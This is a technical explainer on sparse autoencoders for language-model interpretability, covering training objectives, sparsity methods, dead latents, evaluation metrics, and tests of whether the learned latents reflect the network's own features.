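Row i of the n × d matrix W_enc determines which inputs activate latent i. Column i of the d × n matrix W_dec, written vᵢ, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The vector b_pre starts near the middle of the recorded activations, and b_enc contains one constant per latent, which makes that latent easier or harder to activate. Training adjusts all four to minimize the average of

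L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over the recorded vectors. Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latent activations, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Without a further restriction, training could make the second term as small as it liked by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale each column to length 1 after every training step.

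This objective has no term for what the latents mean or how the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the latents' effects on the network's output can then serve as an independent test.

### Three directions in a plane

The earlier example of three features in a plane shows what the encoder can and cannot recover. The feature directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors 120° apart, so the dot product of any two different directions is −½. Suppose that after training, these directions are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, and the biases are zero. Latent i then outputs ReLU(vᵢ · x).

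| Features present | x | Sums before the ReLU | z | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | v₁ | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | v₁ |
| First and second at strength 1 | v₁ + v₂ | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | ½(v₁ + v₂) |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | v₁ + 0.4v₂ | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8v₁ |

When two features are both active at full strength, the encoder recovers each at half strength because each direction subtracts ½ from the other's sum. If one feature is much weaker than the other, the encoder doesn't detect it.

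Different weights don't fix this. A latent that computes w(vᵢ · x) + b is right in the first two rows only if it outputs 1 both when the dot product is 1 and when it is ½. That requires w = 0, so the latent would output 1 on every input.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is present with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are present with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 50% of inputs at p = 0.5, 2.8% at p = 0.1 and 0.03% at p = 0.01. Features can be recovered well when they are rare, even though their directions overlap just as much as when they are common.

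A slower method could do better with the same directions. For each x separately, it could search for the z with no negative entries and the smallest sum that reproduces x exactly. This gives the true strengths, (1, 1, 0) in the second row and (1, 0.4, 0) in the third. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods but chose the simple encoder, partly because it can handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself can't access, since the network's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

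The worry is reasonable, but a weak encoder may also miss features that the network does use, through several later layers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They cite recent work that measures the gap between a shared encoder and a separate search for each input, and add that closing the gap would not prove that the resulting codes are the intended features.

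### Ways of enforcing sparsity

We want to limit the number of active latents, written ‖z‖₀ or L0. This number changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is a continuous substitute, but it penalizes strong activations more than weak ones and so makes all of them too small.

This effect is called shrinkage. For one latent with a unit direction and activation z, and a feature of strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is reconstructed as 0. Gao and colleagues looked for shrinkage in trained SAEs by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for better activation values. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the better values were higher on average. Using them closed only part of the gap to the best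 alternative, so shrinkage isn't the only problem with the penalty.

Another drawback is that λ controls the number of active latents only indirectly. Gao and colleagues had to try five values of λ and four learning rates to get a fair baseline.

Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, separate the decision that a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is:

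z = H(p) ⊙ ReLU(q)

Here p and q are two weighted sums of the input for each latent, and H is a step function that equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate p, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes in q. This makes the model more complicated. A step function has zero slope, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate through it, and the gate needs its own reconstruction term. The researcher still has to tune λ.

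JumpReLU SAEs need only one sum per latent. Latent i has a learned threshold θᵢ and outputs

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

and the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀ penalizes the number of active latents itself. In the one-latent case, keeping a feature of strength a now costs λ whatever its strength, and dropping it costs a². The best choice is to keep it at full strength if a is greater than √λ, which is about 0.45 for λ = 0.2, and to drop it otherwise. Nothing shrinks.

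The gradient is again a problem, because a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect but occasionally turns a latent on or off. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient that applies only to sums within a narrow window around the threshold. The window's width must also be chosen, and He and colleagues fix it at 0.001.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty altogether. The encoder keeps the k largest sums and sets the rest to zero,

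z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)),

and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 exactly, which makes SAEs easier to compare. The obvious drawback is that every token gets k latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

TopK SAEs also adapt to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues let a trained SAE use many more latents than that, the reconstruction got worse. Adding the loss at 4k during training, with a weight of one eighth, prevented this but made the result at k slightly worse. Nobody knows the right k for a real network in advance, and a poor choice can make the SAE miss most of the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues on data that came from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

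BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. For a batch of B inputs, it keeps the B × k largest sums in the whole batch, so each input keeps k on average. Suppose k = 2 and two inputs have the sums (5, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0.5, 0.2). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. During training, the code for a token therefore depends on the other tokens in its batch. After training, the researcher estimates a fixed threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE, so that the code depends on the token alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that results were mixed when they compared it with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B.

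Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the dictionary instead of the selection rule. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

L = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐʲ⁾‖², with m₁ < m₂ < … < n,

where x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ uses only the first m latents. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can alone, and then again as part of the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. This pushes the early latents towards general features and leaves the specialized ones for later. It is meant to reduce absorption, in which a specialized latent takes over part of a general latent's job.

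The full dictionary can't reconstruct better than one trained only for reconstruction, and is generally somewhat worse. Matryoshka and BatchTopK can be combined. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) use the combination in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* because of its strong results on interpretability benchmarks, but they still find absorption in it.

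Researchers have not agreed on which of these methods is best. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best reconstruction overall for a given number of active latents. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU because the paper on Gemma Scope, an earlier collection of SAEs, reported that it performed slightly better than TopK and gated SAEs. The two findings may be compatible, since the threshold method that Gao and colleagues tested used an L1 penalty rather than the L0 penalty.

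### Dead latents

A latent that is zero on an input gets no gradient from that input, just like an inactive ReLU neuron. A latent that is zero on every input can therefore stay dead for the rest of training, which leaves the dictionary with fewer working latents than it contains.

Dead latents are most common in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million latents. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of these were alive, so the other 65% took up memory and computation without contributing anything.

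Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by resampling. At intervals during training, they looked for latents that had been inactive for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues used two other measures. They started training with each encoder row parallel to the matching decoder column, so that a latent responds to the direction it writes. They also gave the dead latents a task, which was to reconstruct what the living ones had missed. If e = x − x̂ is the remaining error and ê is a reconstruction of e from the 512 or so dead latents with the largest sums, the loss becomes

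‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α typically 1/32.

The extra term gives dead latents a gradient again and adds about 10% to training compute. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 were dead. Resampling kept dead latents about as rare in the smaller SAEs trained for comparison.

The number of active latents also affects how many latents die. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies vectors that represent abstracts of scientific papers, reports dead latents only at the lowest setting of 16 active latents, and these had recovered by the end of training. Any count of dead latents is approximate, though, because a latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would look dead in most samples of 10 million.

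### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers usually report three numbers for a trained SAE. One is the average L0. Another is the variance explained, which compares the squared error with that of always predicting the mean activation vector x̄:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. Gao and colleagues report the fraction in this formula, the normalized error, so an error of 0.2 means that the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

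The remaining number measures how much the reconstruction error affects the network's predictions. The researcher runs the source model with x̂ in place of x and measures the increase in its cross-entropy loss. A small error can raise the loss a lot if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, and a large error can have little effect. In the Qwen3 models, He and colleagues found that a target L0 of 160 rather than 80 made little difference to the variance explained but generally led to a smaller increase in loss.

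Some studies express the increase in loss as a percentage by comparing it with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The SAE has then recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. The largest SAE on GPT-4 also scored 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream destroys the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and found that it was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By that standard the reconstruction leaves out a great deal, which would also be missing from any simpler model that uses only these latents.

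### Width against active latents

A reconstruction improves with more latents in the dictionary or with more of them active at a time. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the normalized error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 that they had trained until the error stopped falling:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term falls as n grows, and the second depends only on k. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

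| Active latents k | n = 131,072 | n = 1,048,576 | Second term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, making the dictionary eight times as wide lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.36. Keeping the original width and increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers it from 0.42 to 0.34. The wider dictionary takes about 31 times as much computation to train, because the number of training tokens required grows roughly as n^0.65 and the work per token roughly as n, where n is the dictionary's width. Extra active latents add little computation to training, but anyone who wants to understand what the network does on a token then has to read 128 entries instead of 32.

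The last column suggests that a wider dictionary would never explain more than about 80% of the variance at these values of k. Gao and colleagues mention structureless noise in the activations as one possible reason. However, this limit comes from a fitted curve, not a mathematical bound. An infinitely wide dictionary could contain a direction for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent, though it would be useless because it would just list the data.

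The same thing can happen in the plane example if we add three latents with the directions −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃, and let each of the six latents output ReLU(2u · x − 1), where u is its own direction. Since v₁ + v₂ = −v₃, the latent for −v₃ reconstructs that pair exactly. The new dictionary reconstructs every single feature and every pair at full strength without error, using only one active latent each time. It has lower error and lower L0 than the dictionary of the three true features, but half its latents stand for pairs that the network never stored as separate features. So the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 isn't necessarily the one with the best features.

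Other studies find similar trade-offs. For the astronomy abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the error with 16 active latents was about 0.61 n^−0.12, where n is the width of the dictionary. Doubling the width therefore lowers the error by 8%, and halving the error would take a dictionary more than 300 times as wide. Narayanaswamy and colleagues kept the width at 4,096 and varied the number of active latents (L0). On the small language model Pythia-160M, their baseline SAE explained 72.2% of the variance with 20 active latents, 77.4% with 40, 82.3% with 80 and 87.8% with 160. Over the same range on the larger Gemma 2 2B, the variance explained rose from 53.5% to 69.9%, but the average accuracy of small classifiers built on a few of the latents rose only from 74.5% to 75.7%.

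The lower figures for Gemma are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger source models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. They also found that k can be too large. GPT-2 small has activation vectors of length 768, and at k = 512 many latents were active on a large share of tokens. The SAE was then close to an ordinary change of coordinates, and its latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

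### SAEs in current use

Recent public collections have much narrower dictionaries than the 2024 SAEs that had tens of millions of latents, but they cover far more of each network. He et al. compare their collection with four others. Three of these include transcoders as well as SAEs. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the block's activations.

| Collection | Source models | Sites | Widths | Sparsity method |
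|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32K to 80K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |

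The last row describes the collection by He and colleagues, which covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but so far only the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8B model. The SAEs were all trained with the same method, so comparing them shows at which sites and layers SAEs work well. In the 1.7B model, SAEs on the residual stream and on feed-forward outputs preserved the model's performance better than those on attention outputs. They did well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few, and gradually better after that.

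A wider dictionary didn't always help. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65K latents preserved performance less consistently across layers than those with 16K at the same L0. He et al. suggest that the wider SAEs split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this.

Such a collection of SAEs can be much larger than the model it is trained on, which is a drawback when the goal is a simpler model. The activation vectors of Qwen3-1.7B have 2,048 entries, so an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 270 million weights. One SAE for each of three sites in 28 layers brings the total to more than 22 billion, about 13 times as many as the model itself has. With 80 active latents per layer, the description of a single token has 2,240 entries for the residual stream alone, compared with roughly 1,000 active neurons per token in T5-Base. The advantage of an SAE is that its entries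 can be meaningful individually.

### Reading the latents

To find out what a latent means, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did this in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) for an SAE with 36,864 latents on a layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model, kept the 16 contexts with the highest activation for each latent, and had GPT-5 mini write a short description of what those contexts have in common. A person could check only a small fraction of so many latents by hand.

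Many of the descriptions are specific. One latent is active on the names of keyboard keys and shortcuts, and another on punctuation at the ends of sentences. Other latents look no more specific than a polysemantic neuron. The description of latent 11714, for example, covers file extensions, the M in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

A clear description based on a latent's strongest activations can also be wrong, because those activations are not typical. Most latents in the GPT-2 small SAEs seemed interpretable to Gao and colleagues even on randomly chosen activations, but for GPT-4 a large share of such activations didn't fit a single meaning. Descriptions can also be too broad, a problem that had already affected work on single neurons. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, in which one neuron was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and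 "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high score from an automatic test because it covers every case in which the neuron is active, and the test gave too little weight to other sentences containing "stop", where the neuron is inactive.

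## Testing whether the features found are the network's own

A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) with k = 32 describes every vector with 32 latents, even random noise, so the sparsity of the description is not evidence that the network itself stores or uses anything sparse. If the latents reflect the SAE's training objective more than the network's computation, any decision tree built on them will too.

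### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so some tests use artificial data. The researcher picks a list of feature directions, adds a few of them together at varying strengths to form each vector, and trains an SAE on the vectors. A feature counts as recovered if one of the SAE's latents has almost the same direction, usually with a cosine of at least 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

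Recovery can fall sharply when k is too large, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a similar fall in a different artificial model, which represents 22 features well:

| Active latents k | Reconstruction loss | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
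| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The reconstruction gets about 34 times better while nearly all the features disappear from the dictionary. With more latents available for each vector, the SAE can reconstruct a feature by combining several directions, none of which matches the feature itself. In a real network we would see only the loss, so we would probably choose k = 13.

At about four active latents, the L1 penalty recovered 77% of features, fewer than TopK, and it also got worse as more latents became active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to recover features, which adjusts each latent's bias during training until the latent is active about as often as a preset target. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method recovered every feature when its targets covered the frequencies at which the features occurred, but only 3.9% of them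 when the targets were wrong. The true frequencies for a language model are unknown.

These artificial tests may also be too easy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier tests typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas real SAEs often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. Their test puts 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. In a space of that size, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so an average cosine well above zero is not evidence that a dictionary has recovered the features.

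### When recovery is provable

Chen and colleagues also ask when the data determine the features. They write the recorded activations as X = HV, where each row of V is a feature direction and each row of H holds the nonnegative strengths of the features on one input. Many pairs of H and V can give the same X. Reordering the features leaves X unchanged, as does doubling a direction and halving its strengths, or splitting one feature into several pieces that add up to it.

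They prove that the features are determined, apart from these ambiguities and a small error, if the data meet four conditions:

- Each input contains at most a fixed number of features.
- A feature that is present is, on average, not very weak.
- Any two feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- No feature occurs too often together with any other. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain a particular second feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

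The last condition, a limit on how often features co-occur, is the hardest to meet. The limit is 1/16, or about 6%, for 256 features, and would be 0.8% for 16,384. When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the 6% limit.

Real concepts often violate this condition. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so if a network has a feature for each, the mathematics feature is present on every input that contains the algebra feature. The theorem doesn't guarantee recovery in that case, though recovery may still be possible.

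Chen and colleagues then prove that a simplified form of their training method finds all the features when the conditions hold. The proof assumes that feature directions are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and that only the latents' weights are trained, with the biases fixed. It does not cover the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in public collections.

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder can give wrong codes, because it computes each code in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe this as trading some precision for speed. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough,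 to return an optimal code for every activation.

In the example of three directions in a plane, the one-pass code for x = v₁ + 0.4v₂ left out the second feature. The squared error is 0.12 and the squared length of x is 0.76, so the SAE misses about 16% of the squared length even though all three of its directions are correct. A rule that tests whether the second feature is present would give the wrong answer here, and improving the dictionary would not help.

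### Repeating the training

We have no list of a real network's true features to compare with, but we can train the SAE again from a different random start (a different seed) and see whether the same latents come back. If a latent appears in only one run, it is hard to argue that the network determined it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

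Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of some latent in the other SAE was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

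Chance can't explain this. GPT-2's activation vectors have at least 768 entries, and among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it.

The unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5% of runs, also seem to matter less than the stable ones, which reappear in at least 95%. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction before passing it to the rest of GPT-2, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still raised GPT-2's prediction error much more. Substrings appear in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, so many unstable latents seem to respond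 to fragments of spelling.

The directions of the unstable latents lie in a reproducible region of activation space, which is a reason not to discard these latents as noise. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE works about as well on another. The SAEs therefore seem to find the same lower-dimensional region but divide it up differently.

More training data makes latents more repeatable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder both selected it and both cosines were above 0.7. These are the shares for Gemma 2 2B:

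| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The reconstructions were already close to the reference at 25 million tokens. An SAE can therefore score well on the usual measures while most of its latents are still subject to change with more training. In one weakly aligned pair, the small SAE's latent responded to the word "average" and to statistical expressions, while the reference's latent responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. The reference can't be treated as ground truth either, because changing only the seed can change the features, and two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens might also learn different ones.

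Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries converge as the data grow, but they assume that all the best solutions share the same features. If two different dictionaries fit equally well, we cannot choose between them by collecting more data.

Consistency also depends on the sparsity method. In three runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chen and colleagues found that TopK gave the least consistent latents, even though Gao and colleagues had found it the best at reconstruction. The L1 penalty was more consistent than TopK and, in three of four comparisons, also beat the method that Chen and colleagues propose.

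### Networks with nothing learned

Repeatability is a limited test because all the runs use the same text, activations and training objective, and any of these could make a latent recur. To find out how much the latents depend on what the network has learned, we can train an SAE on an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still at their random initial values. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several of the settings tested, automatic measures of interpretability gave these SAEs scores similar to those for trained transformers. This is probably because random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. Each word has its own fixed starting vector, and identical words in similar contexts produce similar activations, so an SAE can easily find a latent for the word "the". That latent has a clear description but provides no information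 about what training has added.

Korznikov and colleagues randomize parts of the SAE instead and leave the trained network unchanged. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as an ordinary one on some measure, a high score on that measure can't be attributed to what the ordinary SAE learned in those parts.

The two controls undermine the common argument that because most latents have a sensible description, they are the concepts the network uses. Descriptions that an untrained network could also have produced don't support that conclusion, though neither control implies that trained networks lack features. An effect on the network's predictions is better evidence, because an untrained network's predictions are meaningless to begin with.

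### Splitting and absorption

SAEs can also distort features that the network does have. Feature splitting spreads one feature over several narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of an SAE that may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the network only uses the general category. A related distortion is composition, where a latent for "red triangle" replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

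Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. A general latent remains in the dictionary and works most of the time, but is inactive whenever a more specific latent is active. A latent for numerical quantities might stop responding to dates once a latent for dates exists.

A small example shows why the training objective favours this. Suppose a network represents "mathematics" and "algebra" by perpendicular unit vectors m and a. An algebra text has the activation vector m + a, and any other mathematics text has m. One SAE could use m and a as its directions. Another could use m and (m + a)/√2, with an encoder that computes ReLU((m − a) · x) for the mathematics latent and √2 ReLU(a · x) for the algebra latent.

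| Text | Activation vector | Code with directions m and a | Code with directions m and (m + a)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not algebra | m | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Algebra | m + a | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |

Both SAEs reconstruct both vectors perfectly, but the second never has more than one latent active. Its loss is lower if the penalty counts active latents, and also under the L1 penalty, since √2 is less than 2. So training favors the SAE whose mathematics latent is zero on algebra.

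Suppose we want to extract a rule from this network. Out of 1,000 texts, 100 are about mathematics, including 30 about algebra, and the network outputs 1 on exactly those 100. The obvious rule, "output 1 if the mathematics latent is active", is wrong on all 30 algebra texts and right on the rest. Its fidelity is 97% overall, but zero for a user who only asks about algebra.

Adding "or if the algebra latent is active" fixes the rule. If other latents have absorbed geometry, statistics and so on, each needs its own clause, so the extracted model needs a long list of conditions where the network tests a single feature. The network needs only one test because m · x equals 1 on all 100 texts. A linear probe for mathematics, fitted directly to the activations, could find this direction without an SAE.

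Researchers have reduced absorption but not eliminated it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced 30% of the input tokens with "..." during SAE training, which sometimes separated words that usually occur together. On a scale where higher means less absorption, the score with 20 active latents rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B. With 160 active latents, the ordinary SAEs already scored 97.4 and 99.2, and masking made little difference. This fits the example, since the only benefit of absorption is that the SAE needs one fewer active latent. Allowing more active latents can therefore reduce absorption, but the experiments with known features show that too many can ruin recovery.

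### Latents that miss cases

Absorption is one reason a latent can fail to activate on relevant texts. We can't find these failures by looking only at the texts that do activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activate it.

To estimate it, they collect 15 passages that activate a latent and have a language model write 10 new ones like them. The score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. They don't give the language model a description of the latent, since a bad description would then look like a fault in the latent.

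The main test used an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested latents that were highly interpretable by an automatic measure, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 with a sensitivity of at most 0.2. To check whether the language model had written poor examples, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the intended latent. People judged 79% of these indistinguishable from real activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent, so the failures were mostly due to the latents.

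These results are encouraging on the whole, because about 94% of the interpretable latents were active on more than half of the new passages. However, Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They left out rare latents and those that needed more context than the short passages provided, and the omitted latents may well be less sensitive.

Average sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This happens in all seven types of SAE tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. A wider dictionary gives a better reconstruction, but a rule that uses one of its latents will on average miss more of the cases it should cover.

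### Controlling false discoveries

Anyone who searches tens of thousands of latents for ones that predict a label will find some that do so by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) limits the expected share of these false discoveries by using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but contains no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide.

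Enkhbayar took the 512 latents with the highest average activation in an SAE on Pythia-70M and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He created a knockoff for each latent and fitted a sparse linear classifier to all 1,024 columns. The statistic for latent j is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃_j is its weight on the knockoff. If the latent adds nothing, the knockoff is as likely to win as the original, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W_j ≤ −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W_j ≥ t. The method selects all latents with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

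(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This gave τ = 0.158 and selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have scored lower than their knockoffs by that margin or more, since 12 would have made the ratio 13/129, which is above 0.1.

The guarantee holds only for the average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these particular 129 latents could be false discoveries. It also requires knockoffs drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar uses a Gaussian approximation, but latents that are never negative and are zero on most sentences are far from Gaussian.

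Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. In the knockoff framework, a latent counts as useless if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other latents are known. If splitting had produced two identical latents for "positive review", each would be useless given the other, and a perfect test could reject both. The sentiment labels also come from people rather than from Pythia-70M, so a latent can help predict them even if the model never uses it.

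### Changing a latent

To find out whether the network uses a latent, we can change the latent and watch the output. The simplest way is to compute the code z, change it to z′, decode it and pass the result on to the later layers. The trouble is that this also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the reconstruction error e = x − x̂:

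x′ = W_dec z′ + b_pre + e = x + W_dec(z′ − z).

If only latent i changes, then x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)vᵢ, so the network receives its original activation vector moved a known distance along vᵢ. If no latent changes, the vector stays the same.

In the plane example, the SAE encoded x = v₁ + 0.4v₂ as (0.8, 0, 0), missing the second feature. If we set the first latent to zero and pass on the reconstruction, the later layers receive the zero vector. This removes both features, and we might wrongly attribute the whole effect to the first. If we make the same edit but keep the reconstruction error, the later layers receive 0.2v₁ + 0.4v₂, which preserves the second feature and the part of the first that the latent hadn't captured.

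The edit isolates the effect of moving the activations along vᵢ by that amount. It doesn't show that other directions would have had less effect, so a fair experiment also moves the activations the same distance along comparison directions. The edited vector may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. Setting the latent to a value that it takes on some real input reduces this risk, though its combination with the other features may still be unnatural. Measuring outputs that the edit shouldn't change also helps, since an edit that disrupts everything will disrupt the target too.

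Even a well-controlled edit can suggest the wrong mechanism, as Makelov and colleagues found in 2024. Consider a network with two relevant numbers, c and d. The value of c is 1 or −1 depending on a concept, but no later layer uses it. On every normal input d is 0, though a later layer would respond strongly if it were not. The network recognizes the concept in some other way.

Suppose an experimenter picks the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of c and d. The value along this direction is √2 higher for an input with the concept, (1, 0), than for an input without it, (−1, 0). Moving the second input along the diagonal until its value matches the first's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Because d is now 1, the later layer responds and the answer changes. The diagonal correlates with the concept and controls the output, but the network never used it before the edit. An SAE trained on normal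 activations is unlikely to learn this diagonal, because d never varies in them. A search for directions that change the output is more likely to find it.

An edit can also fail to change the output even though the network uses the feature. A second route may carry the same information, or a different latent may have absorbed the feature. In the mathematics example, setting the mathematics latent to zero on an algebra text does nothing, because it is already zero. We might then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the mathematics feature on such texts, when another latent represents it there.

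### Is the sparsity in the network or in the method?

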